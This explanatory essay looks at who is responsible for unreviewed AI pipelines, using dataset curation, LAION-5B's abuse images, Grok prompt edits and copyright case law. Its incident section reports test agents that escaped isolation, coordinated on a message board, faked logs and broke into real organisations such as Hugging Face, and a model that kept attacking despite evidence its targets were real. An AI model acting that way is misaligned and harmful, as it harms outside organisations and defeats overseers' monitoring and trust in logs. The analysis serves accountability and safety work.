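# Who is responsible when no human saw what an automated pipeline did

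## Automated pipelines and what it means to be responsible for them

An automated pipeline is a series of steps, run by software, in which each step's output feeds the next. Pipelines produce large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which then become steps in other pipelines. The process starts with programs copying billions of pages from the public web and ends with a sentence appearing on somebody's screen or a command running on somebody's computer. People design, pay for and start the steps, but almost everything in a modern pipeline is *unreviewed*, meaning that no person looked at the data, output or action before it took effect.

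An old way of assigning responsibility is to find the person who knew what was being done, such as the writer of a libellous letter. This may not work for an automated pipeline, because when a model prints a stranger's home address or a coding assistant deletes the wrong folder, everyone involved may truthfully say they never saw it happen. Whether that excuses them depends on what they are accused of and their role in the pipeline.

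### From a web page to an agent's action

Suppose somebody posted a page about bicycle repair in 2015. One of the first outsiders to copy it may well have been Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2007 and publishes its snapshots. A crawler would have fetched the page without any employee choosing it.

The next party is the *curator*, meaning whoever assembles, filters and publishes or supplies a dataset. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents this stage in unusual detail for FineWeb, a corpus that the company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Software extracted the text by stripping out menus and page code. It dropped pages on a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and pages that failed rules about quality and repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens (words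 or pieces of words). A program then searched each snapshot for near-copies, aiming to find documents at least 75% alike, and kept one at random from each cluster, which left 20 trillion tokens. More rules of thumb, one of which removed any document containing a curly bracket, reduced the total to 15 trillion.

So a blocklist, some thresholds and possibly a random draw determine whether the bicycle page is kept. Penedo and colleagues compared text-extraction tools partly by eye. When one way of removing duplicates produced disappointing models, they inspected what it had kept from an old snapshot and found more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists there than in what it had removed. They looked at this text to choose a method, and nobody decided whether to keep the bicycle page itself. For most design choices, they relied on test scores from more than 70 small models, which they had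 trained on differently prepared data.

The page may then reappear in different words, because many training mixes now include synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), an outside firm, DatologyAI, curated all the pretraining data for Arcee's model Trinity Large and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. The firm made about 6.5 trillion of those, all web text, by selecting high-quality documents and rephrasing them, for instance as questions and answers. A bicycle tutorial could enter such a mix as a quiz.

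Arcee is the *developer* here, the one who trains or substantially modifies a model, and DatologyAI is the curator. Elsewhere, one company often does both. Training passes the text through the model in batches and adjusts the model's internal numbers after each one. Staff monitor error rates and test scores during training. They could open the batches, which are files, but usually have no reason to unless a score looks wrong. Afterwards, nobody can look the page up in the model as they would in an archive, but the model may still output pieces of it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers extracted memorised personal information from ChatGPT.

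A *deployer* puts the model to use in a product, service or organisation. When a user types a request, the model usually generates a new reply, and the user is normally the first person to read it. The deployer can keep logs and read a sample later, but by then the reply has had its effect.

The last step is different with agents, which are models that can use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. Many agents ask permission before they act, so a person sees the action before it happens, which is rare earlier in the chain. But people often approve without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't catch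 every harmful action, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code. The respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole profession.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged code changes from AI agents on GitHub. As reviewers gained experience, they approved more changes and scrutinised them less, though better code from the agents could account for part of the rise in approvals. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues report, from Anthropic's records, that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. At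 least some of them now watch the agent and intervene instead of checking each step.

### Why nobody reads everything

Inattention explains some of the gaps at the agent stage, but at the data stage there is too much text for a person to read. FineWeb holds 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.25 trillion words at 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 28.8 million words, so reading all of FineWeb would take one person about 390,000 working years.

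No plausible change to the assumptions would make it feasible for people to read every document. Even at twice the speed, it would take 195,000 working years. Reading one document in a thousand at the original speed would take roughly 390 working years, which a large company could pay for. A sample of that size would give a good estimate of how common a defect is, but it would not show whether a particular page outside the sample has that defect, which is what matters to someone whose address leaked on that page.

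Corpora have grown since. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the pipeline of the open-source project Marin, which started a recent run with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, or about 660,000 years of reading. The documents came from 152 open datasets that other people had assembled, so Marin's curators were one step further from the original pages than FineWeb's were. Their software removed 2.33 billion duplicates. To decide how heavily to sample each kind of text, the team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments and fitted a formula to the results.

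Curators therefore use automatic checks in place of human readers, and at this scale even small error rates produce many errors. Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators had run a face detector so that the download script could blur faces. In their own test, the detector found about nine in ten faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million real faces in the dataset. The curators' documentation had disclosed that it was "highly likely" that the dataset contained sensitive material.

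### When agents do the curating

FineWeb's curators at least chose the rules themselves, but later datasets have begun to leave more of those choices to models. A classifier picked the pages for FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection of educational text from FineWeb, and according to *GneissWeb* (2025) it had learned from labels that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) reports a further step, in which a person describes useful training data in ordinary language and a language model follows that description to turn each raw web page into training text or discard it. The large model is too slow to process the whole web, so much smaller models learn to imitate it. They agree with it on 94.6% of the decisions to keep or discard, and they built a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

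Agents can also write the rules for selecting training data. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a pool of 553 million documents and a set of measurements on each, such as its length, its topic and how repetitive it was. The agent wrote a selection program, a small model was trained on the documents it selected, and the agent used the resulting score to try again. An overnight search of up to 200 rounds yielded rules that beat several human-designed methods. The margin over a plain random sample was much smaller, and on the largest model tested the random sample did slightly better at predicting unseen text. One of the winning rules takes a third of its documents entirely at random, scores the remaining candidates, adds random noise to the scores and keeps the best of every three. If someone asks why their page is in the training data, the answer may be that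 it scored well, with random noise added, under a rule no person wrote. The search rewarded only the trained model's performance, so the score did not account for privacy or copyright.

Other groups have handed over more of the job:

- Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, let ordinary coding agents choose 10,000 training examples from 665,000 for a model that handles images and text. Within ten attempts the best agent recovered 59% of the gain from training on everything, against 54% and 52% for two published methods. Left to themselves, the agents mostly adjusted proportions and seldom tried a new idea.
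- Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, a project at Meta with a confusingly similar name, had agents invent training questions from over 10,000 computer science papers, test them on a weak and a strong model, and revise. The agent also did the "eyeballing", the informal look through the data that a human data scientist would otherwise do.
- In the system of Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, agents decide which experiments to run. A human researcher reviews the final strategy and decides whether to adopt it.

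These are research demonstrations, most of them on modest models and pools that people had already cleaned. There is less evidence about production work at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Agent use grew in every category of work, including building "code and datasets", but OpenAI gives no separate figure for datasets. The company says people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy. If the approach of Ding and colleagues becomes normal practice, the human decision about training data will be whether to approve a strategy and its test results, and the person deciding may not have opened a single document.

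### Five things "responsible" can mean

People who disagree about who is responsible for such a pipeline often mean different things by "responsible". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, sort the meanings with a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Being responsible can mean having caused an event, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, or being morally responsible. For pipelines, it helps to treat having to explain what happened and having to pay for it as two further meanings, since they tend to get lost within these four.

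Hong and colleagues recount a case that shows why. Someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to about five billion captioned images, and wanted them removed. One of LAION's authors replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Hong and colleagues don't explain how the records got online, so suppose a clinic employee posted them without permission.

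| Sense | It applies to someone who | In the medical-records case |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused it | contributed a necessary part | the employee, the website, the web archive and LAION |
| Having a duty | had the job of preventing it | the clinic, which had to keep the records confidential |
| Having to give an account | must explain what happened | the clinic for the leak, LAION for the link |
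| Deserving blame | did wrong and had no excuse | the employee |
| Owing compensation | must make good the loss | possibly the clinic, as employer, even if its managers did nothing wrong |

The LAION author's reply is partly right, since only the website could delete the image itself. But it doesn't address whether LAION should explain and remove its own link.

Causal responsibility covers more parties than any other kind. Porter and colleagues use a test on which something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Without LAION's part in the chain, the remaining conditions would not suffice for the records to appear in LAION-5B, so LAION is a cause, and so is nearly everyone else along the chain. Because so many parties qualify, causation settles little. As Porter and colleagues stress, it does not entail blame or liability, and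 focusing on the human closest to the harm can make a scapegoat of that person while others escape. The developer who clicked "approve" on an agent's destructive command is an obvious candidate for such treatment. Porter and colleagues also take the standard view that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, which leaves duties, blame and liability with people and organisations.

Three approaches to an item that no human reviewed start from different senses of responsibility. Under the volitional-conduct test in US copyright law, a court looks for conduct by the defendant that directly caused the copying, whether or not the defendant meant to copy. Philosophers who argue that a responsibility gap exists hold that some harms seem to call for blame even though no person meets the conditions for deserving it. Advocates of attestation want a person or organisation to vouch for the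 training data in a signed statement before anything goes wrong.

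## Finding out what happened and who controlled each stage

Before applying any of these approaches, somebody has to establish what happened at each stage and who could have changed it. Since nobody saw it happen, most of the evidence comes from decisions people made beforehand, such as which sites to crawl or what an agent could connect to, and from the traces those decisions left.

### What to ask at each stage

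It helps to go through the stages one at a time, from data collection to the model's final output or action, and ask the same questions about each.

| Question | Where to look | If there is no such record |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the sources? | Crawler settings, dataset documentation, purchase contracts | The organisation that collected or bought the data still chose them, though the individual may stay unknown |
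| Who set the filters and thresholds? | Version history of the code | Rerun the filter, or test a sample of what it let through |
| Who set the goal and the instructions? | Dated copies of prompts, training objectives and test designs | Run the same model with and without the suspected instruction |
| Who gave the system its permissions? | Access settings and the approvals behind them | The system's actions show what it could reach, but not whether anyone meant it to |
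| What did anyone log? | Logging settings and deletion rules | Somebody chose those settings or left the defaults in place |
| What warnings were there? | Alerts, support tickets, complaints, published research | Ask the people who complained, who often keep copies |
| Who could have stopped it? | On-call lists, rights to switch a system off | Find out who did stop it in the end |
| Who gained? | Budgets, funding agreements, launch plans | Use public accounts and announcements |

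It is worth asking who gained from a system, because whoever paid for a stage could usually have paid for a check on it too. However, gaining from a system does not prove control over it.

Logs are often missing. A company may never have switched logging on, may have deleted old logs on a schedule, or may have the logs and refuse to share them. Each of these is a choice, so a missing log is evidence that somebody controlled that stage, but it doesn't show what the log contained. If nobody wrote down why a filter had a certain threshold, it isn't fair to assume a bad reason. Similarly, a US federal judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to keep it from the other side.

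### Child-abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, the dataset in the medical-records case, in 2022. The dataset is a list of links, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original websites. According to LAION (2023), the links came from Common Crawl and the organisation developed its own filters. One program compared each image with its caption and dropped pairs that matched badly. LAION also used a model to remove images that looked illegal, and a classifier scored images for how likely they were to be unsafe. Users could choose whether to filter on that score.

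Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that had got through. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, most US institutions may not legally view such images, even to verify them, so Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory worked without looking at the pictures. They used perceptual hashing, which turns an image into a short code that barely changes when the image is resized. Child-protection bodies hold lists of codes for known abuse images. The team started from links that LAION's own classifier had scored as very likely unsafe, compared the images' codes with such lists, and then searched for near neighbours of the matches. They found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them.

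The true number was probably higher, because hash lists cover only images that somebody has already reported, many of the links were dead by 2023, and the team mainly searched the part of the dataset where it expected to find the most.

Nobody at LAION picked these links, and the people who made and uploaded the images committed the original crimes. But LAION chose to draw on Common Crawl as a whole, to trust its filters and to publish. It also had reason to expect failures. According to the AI Incident Database article, somebody at LAION had earlier written in its chat channel that there was "no guarantee" that all the illegal images had been removed.

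LAION clearly could have stopped distribution, because it did so as soon as the findings came out, taking its datasets down "in an abundance of caution", according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2023). Eight months later, LAION (2024) announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, made with lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford audit, and kept 5.5 billion pairs. Hash matching is much older than LAION-5B, so LAION could have run a similar check before the first release, though it would have needed the same outside help.

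Withdrawing the list did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone holding the full set had abuse images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid it. Those people can at least use the cleaned release to find and delete the matching entries. Models trained on the data are harder to clean. The Stanford report recommended ending distribution of models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and the company Runway later removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

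Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had funded the dataset's development, as 404 Media notes, so it gained from LAION's work and had some means to pay for better checks. A spokesperson said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* maintains that models such as Stable Diffusion learned directly from abuse images. Both could be right if the filter missed some of the abuse images. Checking the images Stability AI trained on against the same hashes would settle the question.

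In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported abuse images in NudeNet, a collection of about 700,000 pictures that researchers used to train nudity detectors. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in material it had gathered for AI training. Amazon said it had removed them before training, but it could not give details of where they came from, which left child-protection staff with little to act on. Amazon's filter worked better than LAION's, but its records of provenance, meaning where each item came from and what happened to it, were worse, so nobody can trace the original uploaders. Amazon or its suppliers still chose what to collect and whether to keep the address of each file.

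### Models under test that broke into real systems

AI companies test whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks by giving it practice targets in what should be a closed environment. They usually switch off the safeguards that block such behaviour in public products so they can measure what the model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' computers.

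OpenAI ran its own tests. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company recounts how agents that should have worked separately and offline reached the internet, pooled information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face. It calls this evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is accurate, and it would be easy to stop there and say that the model went rogue. But OpenAI's staff had received several warnings:

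- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access that it should not have had.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided that the test need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down an internal software service. Security staff opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board.
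- On 19 July another alert led staff to start shutting the tests down. Agents had entered Hugging Face's systems eight days earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion.

Several people could have stopped the tests before the break-in, including the staff who assessed the June alert and whoever approved the restart in July. But what one team saw in May never reached the managers who needed to know it in July. This was more a fault in how OpenAI passed on warnings than in any one person's judgement. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

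Other decisions made the breach more likely. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's models had also never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, so giving them tasks that might be impossible, with no approved way to stop, pushed them towards cheating. The test's design does not fully explain their behaviour, because their instructions ruled out other routes to a solution and some agents declined to join the attack.

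OpenAI also invited three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a formal window starting on 26 June, though nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The outside report is therefore strong evidence about the agents' actions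 but weak evidence about the staff's. OpenAI made the decisions in May, June and early July, and it is also the main source on them.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked log entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, apparently as small experiments, and that most transcripts were missing some material. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board, which OpenAI had stored separately, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. This kind of check requires a second record that is harder for the system to alter. Without one, investigators would have to either trust the damaged log or discard it.

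Anthropic first had to work out which company had set up what. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. In six of the runs, Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests, and says neither company noticed until the review. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

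In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular says that one of its engineering teams invented a company name for the fictional target, and that a background check failed to reveal that the name matched a real web domain. Irregular also says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, and promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers. That suggests Irregular and Anthropic had no adequate shared record of whether this test should be online. If so, outsiders can't tell who, if anyone, decided to leave the connection open. They can still tell who controlled each stage. Irregular built the environment, Anthropic wrote the prompt and supplied a model without its usual safeguards, and either company could have checked the connection before the first run.

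The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar incident, but it had switched on the internet connection deliberately, as was its normal practice at the time. In its tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

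Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In a September follow-up, the company reported that its July search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It then searched more widely, using software and then Claude to pick out suspicious transcripts from roughly 481 million. This search found no others as serious, but any claim that there were no other incidents depends on how good the search was.

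The company also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, largely because the models had described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It now says it relied too much on those descriptions. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its targets were real, and when researchers strengthened that evidence and reran parts of the test, it usually carried on, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous.

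The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the fault lies in the testing supply chain, since the same contractor built the tests in all four incidents. That explains the open connection, but it leaves out what the models did once they were online and Anthropic's own monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence, and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A contractor's mistake could therefore go unnoticed for months.

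The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further than the OpenAI inquiry did. Anthropic says that METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. Access to employees is most useful for establishing who received a warning and what they did with it, because the models' transcripts contain little about either.

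### Grok and the unauthorised change

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X, and no employee reads the replies before they appear. xAI shapes them partly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it adds to every conversation.

In February 2025 users discovered that these instructions told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking for confirmation. The company removed it. On 14 May Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The next day xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It did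 not name the person.

Both explanations end with an individual, which may be correct about causation but leaves out the company's control. The employee decided what to write, but xAI decided how many people could edit the prompt of a public chatbot and whether the software required a second reviewer. The February episode had already shown that one person could change the instructions alone. After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and publish the prompts, all of which it could have done in February.

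xAI did not publish its record of the May edit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change was a prank, one employee's politics or something a manager had asked for. Those possibilities differ a great deal for the employee. They make much less difference to xAI's responsibility for the review process.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Four days later, xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions, rather than a disobedient employee this time. The update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, and xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. The old instructions encouraged Grok to offend people who were politically correct, match the tone of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging, so it echoed extremist users. xAI gained from engaging replies because it had bought X in March.

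Outsiders could check more of this account, because xAI had by then published its prompts with their edit history. The history showed that xAI had added another instruction only days earlier and deleted it on 8 July. That instruction told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI blamed the older lines, which it said it had identified by experimenting with the instructions. To find out how much the newer line contributed, somebody would have to run the same version of Grok with and without it. xAI had written all of these lines and could have removed any of them at any point in those 16 hours.

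## Deciding who made the copy: the volitional-conduct test

Pipeline records often show that several people could have prevented a bad result. A US court deciding a copyright claim has to determine who made the unlawful copy, because the law treats that party differently from those who helped or profited. A party commits *direct infringement* if it copies, adapts, distributes, or publicly performs or displays a work itself, without permission or a legal defence. Direct infringement carries *strict liability*, which means the owner of the work need not prove that the infringer knew about the infringement or was careless. The fact that nobody saw the file is therefore not an excuse in itself.

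That rule caused little trouble while copying took effort, but computers copy everything they handle. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a repairer had copied an operating system merely by switching on a customer's machine, which loaded the software into memory. If loading counts as copying and copying needs no fault, anyone whose computer relays an infringing message is an infringer. Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright’s Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, treats the volitional-conduct test as a response to the harshness of the *MAI* rule. Judges kept strict liability but began to require that the defendant's own conduct had directly caused the copy.

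### How judges built the test

The test began with *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc* (Northern District of California, 1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted writings by the church's founder to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. He used a bulletin board run by Thomas Klemesrud, whose computer passed the messages to Netcom, a large internet access provider. Netcom's software kept each message for eleven days and forwarded it to other computers. The copyright owners sued all three. Judge Whyte accepted that Netcom's computers had made copies, but he ruled that Netcom had not directly infringed. Even under strict liability, he wrote, there should be "some element of volition or causation". Netcom's system handled every message alike, and he compared the company to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it.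 He added that the plaintiffs' theory would make the operator of every Usenet computer in the world liable for a single posting, although Erlich was already liable for it.

Appeals courts followed this trial judge's ruling, although it bound no other court. In the Fourth Circuit's *CoStar Group v. LoopNet, Inc.* (2004), CoStar, which sold property information, had found more than 300 of its photographs on LoopNet's website, where brokers advertised commercial property. They were among roughly 33,000 photographs that LoopNet's customers had uploaded. Two of the three judges ruled that LoopNet was not a direct infringer. They read the statute as requiring that a person's conduct cause the infringement "in some meaningful way", and held that owning a machine that others misuse is not enough.

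Four years later the Second Circuit applied the test outside the internet, in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), which lawyers call *Cablevision*. The cable company Cablevision planned a service that would record television programmes on its own central disks instead of on a box in the customer's home. Studios sued, and the trial judge, Denny Chin, ruled for them because Cablevision owned and ran the equipment, decided which channels customers could record, and had a continuing relationship with those customers. The Second Circuit reversed him. Judge Walker identified two volitional acts, the company's in designing and maintaining a system that existed only to make copies, and the customer's in ordering a copy of a particular programme. He thought the customer's act was closer to the copying, as when a person presses "record" on a video recorder. Cablevision was nearer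 to the copying than a photocopier's owner would be because it chose the channels, but it did not choose the programmes, unlike in its video-on-demand service. Perplexity, an AI search company, has since relied on the same test.

Walker also distinguished asking a clerk for a copy from commanding a machine. A clerk who takes a customer's order and operates the copier makes the copy, so the shop is liable. A machine that obeys automatically "engages in no volitional conduct", so the customer who gave the command makes the copy. He left open whether a company could contribute so much to someone else's copy that it also became a direct infringer.

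The judgment's treatment of temporary storage matters at least as much for automated pipelines. Cablevision's system also passed every channel through temporary storage, whether or not any customer wanted to record it, and nobody disputed that the company did this rather than a customer. The judges excused it because no piece of data stayed there for more than 1.2 seconds, too short for the law to count it as a copy, and not because the company lacked volition. A company that makes lasting copies on its own schedule could not rely on either that reason or a customer's order.

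In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a service that let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet, assigning each viewer one of thousands of small antennas in a warehouse. The majority held that Aereo was itself publicly performing the programmes, because its service resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976. The majority did not mention volitional conduct, but Justice Scalia discussed it in his dissent, writing that the matter usually comes down to "who selects the copyrighted content", the company or its customers. A copy shop's customers bring their own material, whereas a video-on-demand service picks the films, so it can infringe directly even though a customer presses the button. Later courts have adopted much of his explanation.

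*EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016) showed that a company could still be directly liable under the test for copies its software made. MP3tunes ran online lockers where people stored music, and its software added matching album covers. Users had chosen the songs, but the Second Circuit upheld a finding that the company had directly infringed copyright in the covers.

The easiest wording to apply comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Giganews, Inc.* (2017). Perfect 10, which owned tens of thousands of adult images, sued Giganews, a company that sold access to Usenet. Giganews's computers automatically exchanged messages with other companies' computers, and Giganews did not choose the messages, apart from some basic settings such as blocking known child-abuse material. The judges looked for evidence that Giganews had exercised control beyond the general running of its service, selected material,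 or instigated the copying, and found none. They distinguished an earlier case that Perfect 10 had brought over the thumbnail images in Google's search results. The court in that case had found direct infringement at first sight, before considering fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission and on which Google won. Google's system was also automatic, but Google, in the court's words, "initiates and controls" the storage and display of the thumbnails.

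The Second Circuit returned to the subject in *BWP Media USA Inc. v. Polyvore, Inc.* (2019). Polyvore's users "clipped" pictures from other websites and arranged them into fashion collages. Its software displayed and indexed each picture before any employee saw it, and the site came to hold 118 million images. BWP, which licenses celebrity photographs, found at least 79 of its own there. It argued that Polyvore's software did more than users asked by storing each clipped picture in eight extra sizes. BWP had little evidence for this. None of the pictures it listed with extra sizes was among those it was suing over, and it questioned no witnesses under oath during seven months of evidence-gathering. The three judges still set aside the ruling in Polyvore's favour on direct infringement, because Polyvore might have made copies that no user had requested.

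A month earlier, in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit had been more lenient about such copies. VHT photographs houses for estate agents, and its licences generally let them use the pictures only to sell or market the property. It sued the property website Zillow for displaying them after the sale. The judges found no direct infringement for 54,257 photographs on Zillow's main listings. Agents and listing services had chosen and uploaded every picture and certified how long Zillow could use it, and Zillow's software followed those certifications. Elsewhere on the site, users saved photographs to personal boards, and Zillow's software made trimmed or padded copies to speed up the pages. The judges thought this automatic copying was not volitional enough, because users had triggered it by saving the photographs. They did hold Zillow liable for photographs that its moderators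 had selected.

This treatment of resized copies is hard to reconcile with *Polyvore*. The cases may differ because Zillow's extra copies served to deliver a picture that a user had saved, while BWP claimed that Polyvore had created additional versions to display. The three *Polyvore* judges did not resolve this question, so a company whose software makes extra copies may get a different result in New York than in California.

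### Why "volition" means cause

In ordinary English, volition is an act of will. In *Giganews*, the Ninth Circuit rejected that meaning and adopted proximate cause, a concept from the law of accidents and other civil wrongs. A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm, and important enough, for the law to hold somebody liable for it. This is much narrower than causal responsibility. Erlich, Klemesrud, Netcom and even whoever sold Netcom its computer all helped cause the copies on that computer, but the law would treat one of them, or sometimes several, as the proximate cause.

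Because direct copyright infringement carries strict liability, judges could not use the ordinary meaning of "volitional." If a plaintiff had to show that the defendant meant to make an infringing copy, someone who innocently photocopied a protected book would escape liability. Judge Whyte was explicit that a warning could not turn Netcom into a direct infringer, because knowledge is irrelevant to direct infringement. A company can therefore infringe directly by accident, but it does not necessarily do so when customers misuse a copying system it deliberately built, even if it expected some of them to.

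Not every judge accepts this reading. The judges in *Polyvore* agreed on the result in an eleven-sentence opinion, then wrote separately (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Second Circuit Judges Brawl Over the Meaning of “Volition” in Copyright Cases*, 2019). According to IPKat's *U.S. Second Circuit Cannot Agree on the Meaning of Volitional Conduct* (2019), Judge Walker understood volition as choosing to do the act that causes the infringement, Judge Newman understood it as proximate cause, and Judge Pooler took no side but listed policy considerations. Walker's version still doesn't require an intention to infringe, but it could cover a company that deliberately has its software make extra copies, even where a user's upload was the more important cause.

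### Four questions to ask about a copy

The cases don't supply a formula, but their reasoning can be put as four questions:

1. Which copy is the claim about? One system may make several copies of the same work, and different parties may have made them, as with Cablevision's recordings and its temporary storage.
2. Who selected the work? Offering a whole channel or accepting any upload is weaker evidence than picking a particular film or photograph.
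3. Did a specific request from a user trigger the copy? If the system would have made it anyway, the user is a poor candidate.
4. How close was the defendant's own act to the copying? Designing and maintaining a system is usually remote, while operating the copier or choosing the picture for publication is close.

| Defendant and copy | Who selected the work | What triggered the copy | Direct infringer? |
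|---|---|---|---|
| Netcom, stored messages | Erlich | Erlich's posting | No |
| LoopNet, property photographs | The broker | The broker's upload, followed by a staff member's approval | No, by two votes to one |
| Cablevision, recordings | The customer, from channels the company carried | The customer's order | No |
| Cablevision, temporary storage | The company took in every channel | The system, with or without an order | No, because the data did not last long enough |
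| Giganews, Usenet images | Users | Users' postings and requests | No |
| Polyvore, extra sizes | The user | Possibly the software alone | Undecided |
| Zillow, main listings | Agents and listing services | Their data feeds | No |
| Zillow, moderators' choices | Zillow's moderators | Their selection and tagging | Yes |

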